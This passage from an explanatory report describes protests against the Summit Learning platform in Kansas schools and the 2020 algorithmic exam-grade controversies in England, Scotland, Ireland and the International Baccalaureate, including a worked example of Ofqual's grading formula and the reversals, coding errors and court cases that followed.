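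On 29 January 2019 pupils at McPherson Middle School walked out and spent hours outside making signs. Jones put their number at over 30 in *The Peak of Learning*, an article on McPherson College's website, while a boy who took part told Bowles that he had joined about 50 others. High-school pupils in Wellington staged a sit-in, and their parents put up yard signs, one of which read "Don't Plummet With Summit". A Wellington councilman said that about a dozen parents had taken their children out of the public schools after the autumn term and that nearly 40 more families planned to follow by summer.

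Surveys in the two towns had opposite results. In McPherson, 77 percent of the middle-school parents who answered the district's survey preferred that their child not be in a Summit classroom, and more than 80 percent said their children had raised concerns. In Wellington, according to Summit Learning, 80 percent of high-school families "showed support" for the program. Neither survey's published results include the number of replies, and Summit did not publish the question asked in Wellington. Unhappy parents may have been more likely to respond in McPherson, and "support" might include mild approval in Wellington. Parents in the two towns may also have held different views.

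McPherson compromised by letting up to 225 pupils opt out the following year, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *McPherson KS students join the rebellion vs Summit and depersonalized learning*. Wellington was still using Summit when Bowles's report appeared in April. The New York Times later corrected a damaging claim in that report, which had linked a girl's epileptic seizures to Summit although her school did not use the platform.

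Tavenner called the Kansas protests largely nostalgia and said the objectors liked schools the way they were. Nostalgia explains little about people like Tyson Koenig, a factory supervisor in McPherson who had wanted his children "on the cutting edge". He watched his son's fourth-grade class, thought the pupils looked like zombies, and moved both children to a Catholic school, although the family was not Catholic.

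### How many schools left, and what pupils learned

Summit's main answer to its critics was that most schools stayed, and it told reporters that only 10 percent quit each year. The education news site Chalkbeat, which also receives CZI money, obtained the records and calculated a rate of 18 percent (*Summit Learning, the Zuckerberg-backed platform, says 10% of schools quit using it*). Summit had averaged the rates for its first three years, which gave the 19 schools in the first year as much weight as the 338 in the third, and had left out four schools that quit soon after joining. A quarter of the schools signed up in 2017-18 had left a year later.

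That quarter comes to about 85 schools, far more than the number of known revolts. In October 2018, Tabor knew of only one district that had removed Summit because parents protested. Some other departures surely followed complaints that no newspaper reported, but a Summit spokesperson also gave ordinary reasons for leaving, such as a new principal or a district's move to a common curriculum. Since adoption was free, many schools may have seen it as a trial.

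Summit also cited its March 2019 survey of 1,700 teachers, in which 95 percent said the program had improved their students' experience and 94 percent said it had made them better teachers. But the respondents were attending Summit's own training, and schools that had dropped the program would have had no reason to send teachers. In a later national study, described in Transcend's *The Whole Student System* (2024), a smaller majority, 65 percent of 1,418 teachers, believed that Summit had improved their instruction.

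There was less evidence on pupils' learning. Summit helped pay Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research to design an evaluation, then declined to go ahead with it (Chalkbeat, *Summit Learning declined to be studied, then cited collaboration with Harvard researchers*, 2019). Tavenner had ruled out assigning schools at random because that would deny the program to schools that wanted it. The Harvard researchers, Tom Kane and Martin West, then offered to compare Summit pupils with others in the same school, or schools that had adopted the program with similar ones that had not. Tavenner objected that a study could burden teachers and stop Summit from changing its product, and a spokesperson said that standardized tests were poor measures of the skills it taught. Kane and West replied that their plan would not have prevented changes, and that a program changing too fast to be worth measuring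 should not yet be in hundreds of schools. Summit's website still listed the Harvard center among its collaborators, and schools used the connection to defend their choice of the program.

The remaining studies are inconclusive. Researchers at CREDO, a Stanford group, found in 2017 that attending Summit's own charter schools slightly lowered reading scores and had no clear effect in mathematics, but they covered only a small part of the network and none of the outside schools. A University of Michigan evaluation in Dexter, Michigan, found higher reading and mathematics scores among Summit pupils than among others in the district. NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, responded that the same evaluation showed Dexter's pupils beating the national median on the PSAT, a college-preparation test, whether or not they used Summit. That doesn't refute the first result, but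 it suggests that Dexter was already a strong district. In a January 2019 report obtained by Chalkbeat (*Summit Learning reports highlight big ambitions for personalized learning*, 2019), Summit said that its schools had "performed as expected on traditional measures". Parents who called the program an experiment on their children therefore had a point, but there was little proof that it harmed learning.

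### Why the revolts stayed local

inBloom had so few committed clients that losing New York finished it. Summit had about 380 separate adopters in 2018-19, and when Cheshire left, the others could carry on as before. No state or federal body had made the program compulsory, so opponents had no national rule to repeal. A parent in Wellington could vote against her own school board but had no say over McPherson's, let alone over a school in Brooklyn.

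Local wins were easier because schools and districts adopted Summit separately. The Cheshire parents had to persuade only one superintendent, and did so within weeks of starting their petition. But each win also removed a group of motivated opponents. Cheshire's parents had little reason to keep campaigning once their schools had dropped Summit, and McPherson's opt-out probably satisfied many of the families who cared most. Haimson's coalition circulated fact sheets and linked the disputes, but it could not get them settled in a single decision. Only Summit and its funders could have ended the program everywhere, so the Brooklyn students were sensible to write to Zuckerberg, although he did not depend on their parents' votes.

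Monica Bulger, who had led the inBloom study, told Schwartz in December 2017 that the first two withdrawals did not foreshadow massive resistance to such programs. Walkouts followed, but she was right about the scale. New disputes kept appearing one district at a time. Rush's *Students walk out to protest resignations, learning platform* reported that pupils in Santa Fe Trail, another Kansas district, protested in October 2020 after several teachers resigned, and that one pupil blamed Summit for driving them out. In March 2023 the school board in Davis, Utah, was still discussing whether to let each school decide, according to the Davis Journal's *School board votes on next steps for Summit Learning platform* (2023).

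The protests may have had more effect on schools that had not yet joined, and counts of departures don't include those schools. A 2016 grant report had set a target of about 50,000 schools, half the country's public schools, by 2025. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that about 400 schools were in the program in 2019, roughly the same as a year earlier.

### The program after 2019

Summit handed the platform to a separate nonprofit, T.L.P. Education, in 2019. The program took the name Gradient Learning for the 2024-25 school year, when the organization rebuilt the software on Canvas, a widely used classroom system, and brought in curricula from outside publishers. Schools now had to adopt only one subject in the first year, and mentoring became optional. Gradient Learning attributed the changes to feedback from its schools. They also addressed two old complaints, that the web links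 were haphazard and that teachers had no time for mentoring.

By late 2024 the new version had reached more than 160 schools and 33,000 pupils, less than half of Summit's 74,000 in 2019. Ordinary turnover, rather than the revolts, could account for most of that decline. If 400 schools had kept leaving at 18 percent a year and none had joined, about 150 would have remained after five years.

In February 2026 Gradient announced the program was moving to Transcend, a nonprofit promoting new school designs. Curmudgucation's *Zuck's Ed Tech Baby Goes With A Whimper* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, noted that Tavenner was a lifetime member of Transcend's board. The program now operates as Prism, according to Transcend's *Prism*.

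## The exam grades of 2020 in Scotland and England

Schools dropped Summit one at a time because each district had adopted it separately. The 2020 grading formulas affected every school-leaver in a country on the same morning, and one minister could cancel them for everybody. Scotland reversed its results after a week, and England reversed its results after four days.

### Why governments wanted calculated grades

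On 18 March 2020, shortly before the pandemic closed England's schools, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Parliament that the summer's exams would not take place. Universities and employers still needed grades by August, but the exam boards had very little evidence on which to base them. According to the Economics Observatory, reforms begun in 2012 had cut back coursework and made most A-levels depend on final exams. The number of students taking AS levels, an optional exam halfway through the course, had fallen from 270,500 in 2016 to 64,810 in 2018.

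Ofqual therefore turned to teachers. Schools had to estimate each student's grade in each subject and rank the students within each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages published on results day, explains the reasoning. Research had found that teachers are better at comparing their students than at predicting their grades, and that their predictions tend to be optimistic. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. That is reasonable for one student, but every year some students have a bad day, so good-day grades for a whole country add up to better results than any real year group would achieve. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard.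 Without some adjustment, a student at a strict school would have lost out to an equally good student at a generous one.

Ministers also wanted the national results to look normal. In his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), dated 31 March, Williamson formally directed Ofqual's chief regulator to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to the direction and opened a public consultation. Few people objected at the time. Angus Walker, then Williamson's special adviser, recalled in Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* that politicians and unions agreed on the need to hold grades down.

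The teachers' grades arrived in June and were much higher than any previous year's. They would have raised the share of A-level entries at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51 to 65 percent.

### England's formula, with an invented class

Ofqual's method predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then used the teachers' ranking to decide which students got them. Except in small classes, the grades that teachers had proposed played no part. For each grade, the calculation was:

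P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of this year's class who should get that grade or better. C is the share of the school's students who got it in the same subject over the previous three years.

The terms p and q adjust for a class that is stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual sorted students across the country into ten bands by their average score at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16, and calculated how often students in each band went on to get each A-level grade. In its report's example, 78.6 percent of students in the top band got an A or better, against 1.1 percent in the bottom band. Applying these national rates to the school's past students gives p, and applying them to this year's students gives q. If q is larger than p, this year's class had better GCSE results than past students, and the school's share of good grades goes up.

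The exam boards cannot match every student to a GCSE record, so the correction is multiplied by r, the proportion of students with a matched record in this year's class or among the past students, whichever is lower. If r is zero, the class is given the school's past results.

Suppose a school has 20 A-level history students and had 60 over the previous three years. GCSE records exist for 16 of the 20 (80 percent) and 54 of the 60 (90 percent), so r is 0.8.

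| Grade or better | C (past share) | p | q | P | Students who get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 6% | 8% | 6.6% | 1st |
| A | 20% | 22% | 27% | 24% | 2nd to 5th |
| B | 50% | 48% | 53% | 54% | 6th to 11th |
| C | 80% | 76% | 81% | 84% | 12th to 17th |
| D | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91.6% | 18th |
| E | 95% | 98% | 99% | 95.8% | 19th |
| U (fail) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20th |

For grade A, the share is 20 + 0.8 × (27 − 22) = 24 percent. To assign individual grades, the method subtracted a half from each student's rank and divided the result by the number of students. The fifth student is at 4.5/20, or 22.5 percent, which is inside the top 24 percent, so she gets an A. The sixth is at 27.5 percent and gets a B.

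Now suppose the teachers had proposed two A*s, five As, seven Bs, five Cs and one D. The formula lowers nine of the 20 grades. The student ranked last, whose teachers expected a D, fails. She fails because 5 percent of the school's past students failed, and the correction for this year's better GCSE results is too small to raise her grade. The only information the formula uses about her own work is that her teachers ranked 19 classmates above her.

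In the Economics Observatory's similar example, also with 20 students, the formula gives A*s to 1 percent of a school's students. The best student is placed at 2.5 percent, so she cannot get one, however good she is. Two other features could also change a student's grade for reasons outside her control. All but the largest schools had to rank students in strict order, even when teachers thought two of them equal, so a grade boundary could fall between them. And because q used the whole class's GCSEs, one student who had been ill during hers could lower the grades available to everyone else.

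The exam boards also placed each school's students on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, according to how comfortably each student fell inside the grade. They then moved the grade boundaries for the whole country until the national results in each subject fitted a separate prediction. The fifth student in the history class had about 509 marks, and an A started at 500, so she would have dropped to a B if the boundary had risen to 510.

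### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do. Mike Cresswell, a consultant whose note appears in Ofqual's report, tried to find the class size below which using the formula was not justified. He ran a standard statistical test on the difference between the teachers' grades and the formula's. With five students or fewer, the test could not show with 95 percent confidence that the teachers had been biased, even if they had given every student the top grade and the formula had given every student a fail.

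Ofqual set its lower threshold at five, but it measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the past years, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Below five, the teachers' grades stood. Between five and 15, Ofqual blended them with the formula, and above 15 the formula alone set the grades. For a school with three years of past results and the same number of students each year, this measure is 1.5 times the class size. A steady class of three kept its teachers' grades, a class of four to nine got a blend, and a class of ten or more got the formula alone. The invented history class scores 30.

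Ofqual knew that this would preserve the teachers' optimism in small classes. It could have lowered the national totals by marking larger classes more harshly, but students in those classes would then have received lower grades to offset other schools' generous ones, so it accepted somewhat higher results overall. In Latin, where 72 percent of schools had small classes, the share of A*s was 19 percentage points above the prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics.

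### The results of 13 August

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the formula lowered 39.1 percent (about 281,000), left 58.7 percent as the teachers had proposed, and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.3 percent of all grades fell by two, and about 1,400 fell by three or more. The share of grades at A or A* still rose by 2.4 percentage points from the year before, to 27.6 percent, so 2020 was a generous year by the usual measure, but the students were comparing their results with what their teachers had expected.

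The rise was uneven.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual described such variation as normal. But in 2019 the changes for these five types were all between −1.1 and −1.9 points, so the gap in 2020 was much wider than usual. The rule for small classes probably explains most of it. According to the Economics Observatory, independent schools entered an average of 64 students for A-levels, non-selective academies 91 and sixth-form colleges 685. A private school's small Latin class could keep its teachers' optimistic grades, while a college's large psychology classes could not. The rule had a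 sound statistical basis and nobody designed it to help private schools, but it looked very bad on results day.

### No new bias, and many wrong grades

Ofqual measured how grades varied with sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language and the deprivation of a student's home area in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and found "no evidence" that the 2020 grading process had introduced bias. In A-level mathematics in 2019, students from the most deprived areas scored 0.09 of a grade lower than otherwise similar students from the least deprived areas. In 2020 the difference was 0.05.

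Schools Week nevertheless states that poorer pupils were more likely to lose grades. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gives this some support. The adjustment cut the share of students whom teachers had placed at grade C and above by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest third and 8.3 points for the richest third. At A and above, the cut was larger for the richest third, at 11.4 points compared with 10.4 for the poorest. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, partly because research has found that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades more than other students'.

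Ofqual's finding seems sound but limited. Ofqual tested whether the gaps between groups had changed, and a method that gives each school roughly its past results is likely to reproduce the old gaps. The test also cannot show whether the right student in each class got the A.

Ofqual had tested its method by predicting 2019 grades and comparing them with the real ones. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 percent of students came within one grade of their real result, once Ofqual had excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. But a student could lose a university place over one grade. In *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, Huy Duong, a father who had studied the plans since the spring, used the same tests to count exact matches and found that the method got about 35 percent of biology grades and about half of French grades wrong. Even at a 25 percent error rate, which he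 considered very conservative, the method would have produced 180,000 wrong grades at A-level and 1.25 million at GCSE.

Ofqual argued that ordinary exams are unreliable too, since two examiners can mark the same script differently. It found that the formula's accuracy was broadly comparable with the consistency of normal marking. This defence is reasonable for some essay subjects. The chance that an exam grade matches the senior examiner's judgement is about 61 percent in English language, but it is 96 percent in mathematics, and Duong pointed out that the formula's accuracy ranged only from 50 to 75 percent. Ofqual's tests also assumed that the rankings were correct. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who must have made some mistakes, so the formula was less accurate than the tests suggested. Nobody can know how much less, because students did not sit the exams.

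The errors also affected some schools more than others. Duong found that between 2017 and 2019 the share of A*s varied by a factor of three at Matthew Arnold School, a state school in Oxford, but by a factor of only 1.1 at Westminster. Past results therefore predict the next year's far better at a school like Westminster.

### Scotland's reversal

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), which sets and awards the country's exams, had used a gentler method than England's. It adjusted a school's grade estimates only if they fell outside a range based on the school's past results. It still lowered about 125,000 grades, roughly a quarter of the total.

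The SQA's own figures showed that students in deprived areas had lost most. At Higher, the exam that Scottish students need for university, the adjustment cut the pass rate from the teachers' estimates by 15.2 percentage points in the most deprived areas and by 6.9 in the most affluent. Ministers replied that deprived students' pass rate had still risen by 4.6 points since 2019, more than affluent students' had. Both sets of figures were right, because teachers had raised their estimates most for students in deprived areas, so the SQA cut more there. But students who had been marked down from their teachers' estimates had little reason to care about the comparison with 2019.

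On Friday 7 August, pupils gathered in George Square in Glasgow. One of their slogans was "Judge my work, not my postcode". The complaint was effective because the method used a school's past results to decide whether to accept its teachers' estimates, and schools in poor areas tend to have poorer results. Opposition parties also prepared a vote of no confidence in John Swinney, the education secretary, which he later survived. Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, apologised on 10 August. The next day Swinney replaced every lowered grade with the teacher's estimate and let students keep any grade that the SQA had raised. The Higher pass rate rose to about 89 percent, from about 75 percent in 2019.

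### From Duong's first warnings to England's reversal

Duong had begun writing to Ofqual in April, in comments on its blog. He also sent the House of Commons education committee evidence based on results from Matthew Arnold School. He argued that the plans had "virtually no chance" of being fair to individual students while also controlling grade inflation. He later recalled that Ofqual kept answering that it was refining the details.

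More than 12,500 people and organisations responded to Ofqual's first consultation, but they could comment only on principles because no finished model existed. Michelle Meadows, then Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, told Schools Week that people had not understood the true impact of the proposals and would have been less positive if they had. On 11 July the education committee called on Ofqual to publish its model immediately for scrutiny, but Ofqual waited until results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in the spring, but they declined to sign the confidentiality agreement it required. Later press reports said that Sir Jon Coles, a former senior official in the education department, had warned Williamson in July about the accuracy of the grades.

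On 21 July Ofqual showed some data at a seminar. Duong, a parent, estimated from one slide that the formula would lower nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, and the Guardian reported his forecast on 7 August, the day of the Glasgow protest. Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who writes often on exam reliability, recounts this in *An A\* in Reputation Management* (Sherwood, 2021) and asks why Ofqual could not have made the same estimate in public.

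Scotland's reversal came two days before England's results day. The government kept its formula but promised that students could appeal if they had done better in a mock exam, and on results day Williamson sent Ofqual a new formal direction. Until then, Ofqual had told schools to keep their proposed grades secret from students and parents, to protect teachers from pressure. Now students could find out what grades their teachers had proposed and see how far the formula had lowered them.

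Over the following days students protested in central London, including outside the education department, where they chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Several prepared to sue. The legal campaign group Foxglove backed Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in London, and the Good Law Project supported a group of other students. Conservative MPs also complained because their constituents' children had lost university places.

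On Saturday 15 August Williamson was still insisting on "No U-turn, no change". The same day, Ofqual published guidance on how mock results would count in appeals, then withdrew it within hours. Mock appeals had been the government's main answer to students who felt cheated, and it was now unclear how they would work. Schools Week describes officials in a room near Williamson's office discussing what to do about a U-turn. On Monday 17 August the government gave in, as did Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used similar methods. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students kept the higher of the two grades. This rule also covered the GCSE results released on 20 August, so younger students gained from a revolt that had ended before they received any grades.

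According to one former adviser, Williamson offered his resignation and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, refused it. Sally Collier, the chief regulator, and Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, both left that month. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, stood down in December.

### A bad model, an impossible instruction or a misjudgement

Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", but by Ofqual's measures the formula did roughly what its designers intended. Walker told Schools Week that "the system did what it was meant to do". The model still had faults. It favoured small classes, forced some students to fail and ignored the results teachers had proposed, even when the gap was three grades. The Economics Observatory argues that a simple sense-check would have caught such cases. *More A-level results style disasters await until we tame the algorithm*, published by the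 RSA, a London charity that works on social policy, suggests that limiting every change to one grade might have helped. But these fixes would have helped fairly few students, because over nine in ten of the lowered grades had fallen by exactly one.

Williamson's instruction is a better explanation than the model for how many students lost grades. Teachers had proposed an A or A* for 37.7 percent of entries, against 25.2 percent the year before. Any method that restored the old figure had to take away a third of the top grades, and a better formula would only have changed which students lost them. But Williamson's wording, "as far as possible" and "similar", could have justified a rise of five or six percentage points. Duong argued that the country should have debated a compromise between strict control and the teachers' unadjusted grades, with proper appeals for anyone the compromise failed.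 Ireland, which issued its results in September, changed its model after seeing what happened in England.

Accounts differ on who chose the instruction. According to Taylor's account in a June 2021 report, Ofqual recommended either socially distanced exams or a leaving certificate that made no claim to equal an A-level, and the government thought neither would command public confidence. Sherwood compared this with an Ofqual paper that MPs later obtained, dated 16 March 2020, two days before the exams were cancelled. In that paper, Ofqual's first choice was to hold exams as usual. It had rejected eight options, including the certificate, and its shortlist of three included teachers' grades adjusted to match earlier results. So ministers gave the order, but Ofqual had already offered them a plan very similar to the one they chose.

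Taylor's broader explanation is more convincing. *Ex-Ofqual chair* (Booth, 2021) reports a talk in which Taylor called the episode a "gross miscalculation" of how officials could reasonably treat people. He said Ofqual had known that many students would get the wrong grade, realise it, and feel a deep sense of injustice. Staff had felt uneasy, but officials thinking about the system as a whole gave too little weight to how those students would feel. Some grades were obviously wrong before results day, but Ofqual left them unchanged because its lawyers warned that late changes might lead a court to throw out the whole method. Several law firms were already planning challenges.

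This explanation also fits the students' anger better than the error rate does. Exams give wrong grades every year, and few people protest. A student who does badly in an exam at least had the chance to do well, and the Economics Observatory similarly notes that an exam result would have been the students' own responsibility. In 2020 the bottom-ranked student at a school with a history of fails could have done nothing after March to pass. The RSA adds that Ofqual began with the data it had, when it should have asked whether any adjustment based on such data could be fair.

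Ofqual shared the misjudgement with the main parties, the unions and the universities, which had broadly supported adjusting the grades. Taylor cites that consensus in his defence. Sherwood, who had been part of it, answers that people had agreed to something they had not seen. He had assumed that exam boards would use a formula to spot suspiciously generous schools and then talk to them. The committee's unanswered request of July and Meadows's admission about the consultation are good evidence for his view. It is still possible that many people would have accepted the plan even if they had fully understood it, and changed their minds only when they met someone who had lost a university place.

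### What the win cost

Stacey (2020), then Ofqual's acting chief regulator, reported in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the share of A and A* grades rose by 13 percentage points and the share of GCSEs passed at grade 4 or above by 9 points. Students could keep the formula's grade where it was higher, which pushed results slightly above the teachers' own grades. Results rose far more than in any previous year, and an employer comparing an A from 2019 with one from 2020 could not tell this from the grades.

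Universities faced the more immediate problem. They must accept every student who meets the terms of their offers, and thousands more now did. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but this did not add laboratory space or student housing. Some popular courses had already filled with students whose grades the formula had not changed. The Economics Observatory reports that some universities offered students incentives to wait until 2021, which left fewer places for the next year's applicants.

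The reversal did not help students whose schools had already lowered their grades. Some schools had expected the formula to cut generous grades, so they adjusted theirs to match past results before submitting them. When the government accepted teachers' grades, these students had no higher submitted grades to use. Ofqual would not allow them to appeal on that ground because the schools had made no error. One mother commented on Duong's article that teachers had predicted AAB for her daughter's university application, but the school had submitted BBC.

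The government did not bring back the grading algorithm when it cancelled exams again in January 2021 because of the pandemic. It relied on teachers' grades, with light checks by the exam boards, and 44.3 percent of A-level entries got an A or A*. Ofqual then took two years to bring grades back towards their old level, though Schools Week reports that they have remained more generous than before the pandemic.

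### The official lessons

Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later study of the teachers' grades, acknowledges that the standardization "did not command public confidence". In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent body that checks whether official statistics deserve trust, published a review of public confidence in the grading models used in all four nations of the United Kingdom.

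The review concluded that the exam bodies had acted honestly and tried to give students the most accurate grades they could, and that it would have been extremely hard for any model to win public confidence in the circumstances. But it also found that they had made things worse by putting a great deal of trust in what statistics could do, concentrating on keeping the national distribution of grades stable, and explaining too little about the models' limits. They could also have invited more outside experts to challenge the work. The review advised other public bodies to be open about a model's purpose and weaknesses from the start, and to find out early whether the people affected consider its use acceptable.

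Ofqual could have followed most of that advice in 2020. It had the error rates from its own tests and could have published them before results day. Openness might not have saved the formula, though. Sherwood believes that if the public had seen the details in March, when support for the idea was forming, they would have answered with an uproarious "NO!!!". The government would then have had five months to find another way of awarding grades, instead of four days.

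## The same problem in Ireland and the International Baccalaureate

Ireland and the International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers its diploma in more than 150 countries, also cancelled their exams in 2020. Both asked teachers to estimate grades and then adjusted the estimates statistically, as England did. Ireland's grades stood, even though faulty software had given about one student in ten a grade that was too low. After six weeks of complaints, the IB raised some grades but kept its formula.

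### Ireland's model

Irish students sit the Leaving Certificate at the end of secondary school, and most university places depend on it. On 8 May 2020 the government postponed the exams. Students could take a calculated grade in September, sit the exam once it was safe, or do both and keep the better result in each subject. For the calculated grades, teachers estimated every student's percentage mark in each subject and ranked the class, and principals checked that teachers had applied the same standard.

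*Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020), a guide from Ireland's Department of Education, says the department planned to compare the teachers' marks with national results, each school's Leaving Certificate results from 2017 to 2019, and how the school's class of 2020 had done in the Junior Cycle exams, which students take at about 15. The calculation started from the teachers' marks and changed them only where the statistics gave good reason, whereas England's formula had started from the school's past results.

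Marks also hold more information than grades. A Leaving Certificate grade covers a band of ten marks, so if the model took five marks off a whole class, a student on 87 would fall to 82 and keep her grade, while a student on 81 would fall to 76 and drop a grade. If a teacher gave one student 95 and nobody else more than 70, the marks recorded how far ahead she was, whereas England's ranking recorded only that she came first.

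### Dropping the schools' past results

England abandoned its formula on 17 August, three weeks before Ireland's results day. On 24 August a senior official in the Irish education department told the bodies running the system to stop using schools' past results, and the cabinet approved the change on 1 September. The government also left out a "mapping tool" that would have adjusted marks across the country to match the pattern of earlier years.

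The minister, Norma Foley, had disliked using schools' past results well before the English protests. A judge later quoted her view that what a candidate does in an exam hall "is their effort on the exam paper and nobody else's", according to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. But a student's barrister argued in The Irish Times' *Model would have seen some Leaving Cert grades fall 70%, court hears* that the official's memo gave no reason for the change except public criticism, and that "the fact of the criticism, not its accuracy" had prompted it. Both accounts are plausible, because the English protests gave Foley a strong reason to do what she already favoured.

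Students received their grades on 7 September. The department's statement that day, *Minister Foley congratulates over 60,000 students who will receive Leaving Certificate results* (2020), reported that 16.9 percent of grades, nearly 70,000, were lower than the school's estimate. Another 79.2 percent matched it, and the rest were higher. Schools that the state classes as disadvantaged had a smaller share of grades lowered and a larger share raised than other schools.

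The table compares the English figures with those in the OECD's *Implementation of Ireland's Leaving Certificate 2020-2021* (2023), a review the department commissioned. The Irish figures for top grades cover Higher Level, the more demanding version of each subject.

| | England, A-level | Ireland, Leaving Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Top two grades, 2019 | 25.2% | 21.0% |
| Top two grades, teachers' estimates for 2020 | 37.7% | 33.3% |
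| Top two grades after adjustment | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Grades below the teachers' estimate, all levels | 39.1% | 16.9% |

Teachers' estimates would have raised the share of top grades by similar amounts, 12.5 percentage points in England and 12.3 in Ireland. Each country's formula reduced that rise, to 2.4 points in England and 5.5 in Ireland.

### The coding errors

On 30 September Foley announced that the software contained mistakes. It was meant to assess each class by its Junior Cycle results in Irish, English and mathematics, plus each student's best two other subjects. One faulty line of code, written by the department's contractor, used the worst two instead. The software also counted a civics subject that it should have ignored. The department hired ETS, an American testing organisation, to check the code, and ETS found a third error, which affected students who had not taken all three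 core subjects.

On 3 October the department raised 6,870 results for 6,100 students. It let students whose grades had been too high keep them. Universities had already made three rounds of offers, so students who had missed a place because of the errors were promised it as soon as possible, or for the following year.

Ireland's errors were a clearer failure than England's formula, which had worked roughly as its designers intended. But they caused much less anger, probably because the department found them itself, admitted them and corrected them within days without lowering anyone's grade.

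### The court cases

The department refused to grade Elijah Burke, whose mother taught him at home, on the grounds that a parent could not give a credible estimate. He sued before the results came out. The Nanovic Institute's *Ireland's Calculated Grades* recounts that the High Court found his exclusion "arbitrary, unfair, unreasonable and contrary to law", since a school would have brought in another teacher where there was a conflict of interest. He and another home-schooled student got their grades. The state appealed on the legal principle and lost, finally in the Supreme Court in January 2022. Foley told the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament, that her department had paid €432,514 in legal costs.

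Freddie Sherry, who attended Belvedere College, a fee-paying Dublin school, had almost the opposite complaint from the English students. He argued that the minister had harmed him by removing his school's past results from the calculation. He had hoped to study pharmacy at Trinity College Dublin. His teachers' estimates were worth 542 points for university entry, but his calculated grades were worth 487. In March 2021 Mr Justice Charles Meenan dismissed the case. He found that Belvedere's estimates were far above its students' results in the previous three years, and that keeping the school's history would have made very little difference to Sherry's grades. Sherry did not appeal, which probably ended most of about 70 similar cases, and the state paid 65 percent of his legal costs, according to The Irish Times' *Leaving Cert student not appealing rejection of his lead case*.

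RTÉ's *High Court dismisses Leaving Cert calculated grades challenge* reports Meenan as saying that the system needed public support as well as statistical accuracy, and that the state had to give up some accuracy to get that support.

### Why Irish students did not take to the streets

The warning from England led Ireland to change its model, but a warning alone does not prevent a revolt. Scotland had given England a similar warning, but only two days before the English results. Irish ministers had three weeks, and used them to remove the feature that had caused most offence. The English example could also have encouraged Irish students to protest, since they had just seen protesters win in four days.

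Ireland's cuts were milder than England's, though by less than the percentages suggest. Irish students took about seven subjects each, while most English students take three A-levels, so in both countries the average student had about 1.2 grades lowered. One lowered grade out of seven does less damage than one out of three, especially as Irish universities count only six subjects. But Scotland had lowered about a quarter of its grades, not hugely more than Ireland, and pupils were protesting within three days. Who was marked down may have mattered as much as how many grades were lowered, because Scotland's cuts fell hardest on deprived areas.

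The later exam was a weak remedy. It began on 16 November, and the results would come too late for university that year. About 2,200 of some 60,000 students sat it. Officials could point to the exam when people said that a computer had decided their future, but England had also offered autumn exams, and they did little to calm people there.

University admissions probably mattered at least as much as any of these. English universities make offers that depend on particular grades, so a student who needed ABB and got BBB from the formula knew on results day that she had missed her offer. Irish universities set their entry requirements after the results are in. Irish students got their grades on 7 September and their first offers on 11 September, but could not see their teachers' marks until 14 September, when many already had a place. The government had also added 1,250 places on popular courses.

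The OECD gives more credit to consultation. Officials spoke to the leaders of the two teachers' unions at least twice a week for long periods, and the students' union used surveys of its members to influence decisions. The review concludes that Ireland saw less public distrust than the United Kingdom. However, the review relied heavily on interviews with organisations that had helped to run or negotiate the system, and they probably gave a favourable account. Ofqual had also consulted widely but still faced a revolt.

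Ireland kept the calm by accepting higher grades. Some people who had left school in 2019 had to compete with applicants who had the more generous grades of 2020. One of them, Martha Woods, went to court but withdrew her case after getting a place to study dentistry, Echo Live's *Cork student withdraws legal challenge over Leaving Cert grades* reported. In 2021 the share of top grades rose again, and universities had to award more places by lottery among students with equal points.

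### The International Baccalaureate

The IB normally bases its diploma mainly on final exams. In 2020 it instead used coursework marked by teachers and reviewed by outside examiners, grades predicted by teachers, and "school context", meaning the results of a school's earlier students. Two students with the same coursework and predicted grades could get different results because they attended different schools. The IB did not disclose how much each factor counted, so neither student could work out why. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* notes that the IB denied its model was an algorithm, declined to publish it and said average scores were in line with previous years.

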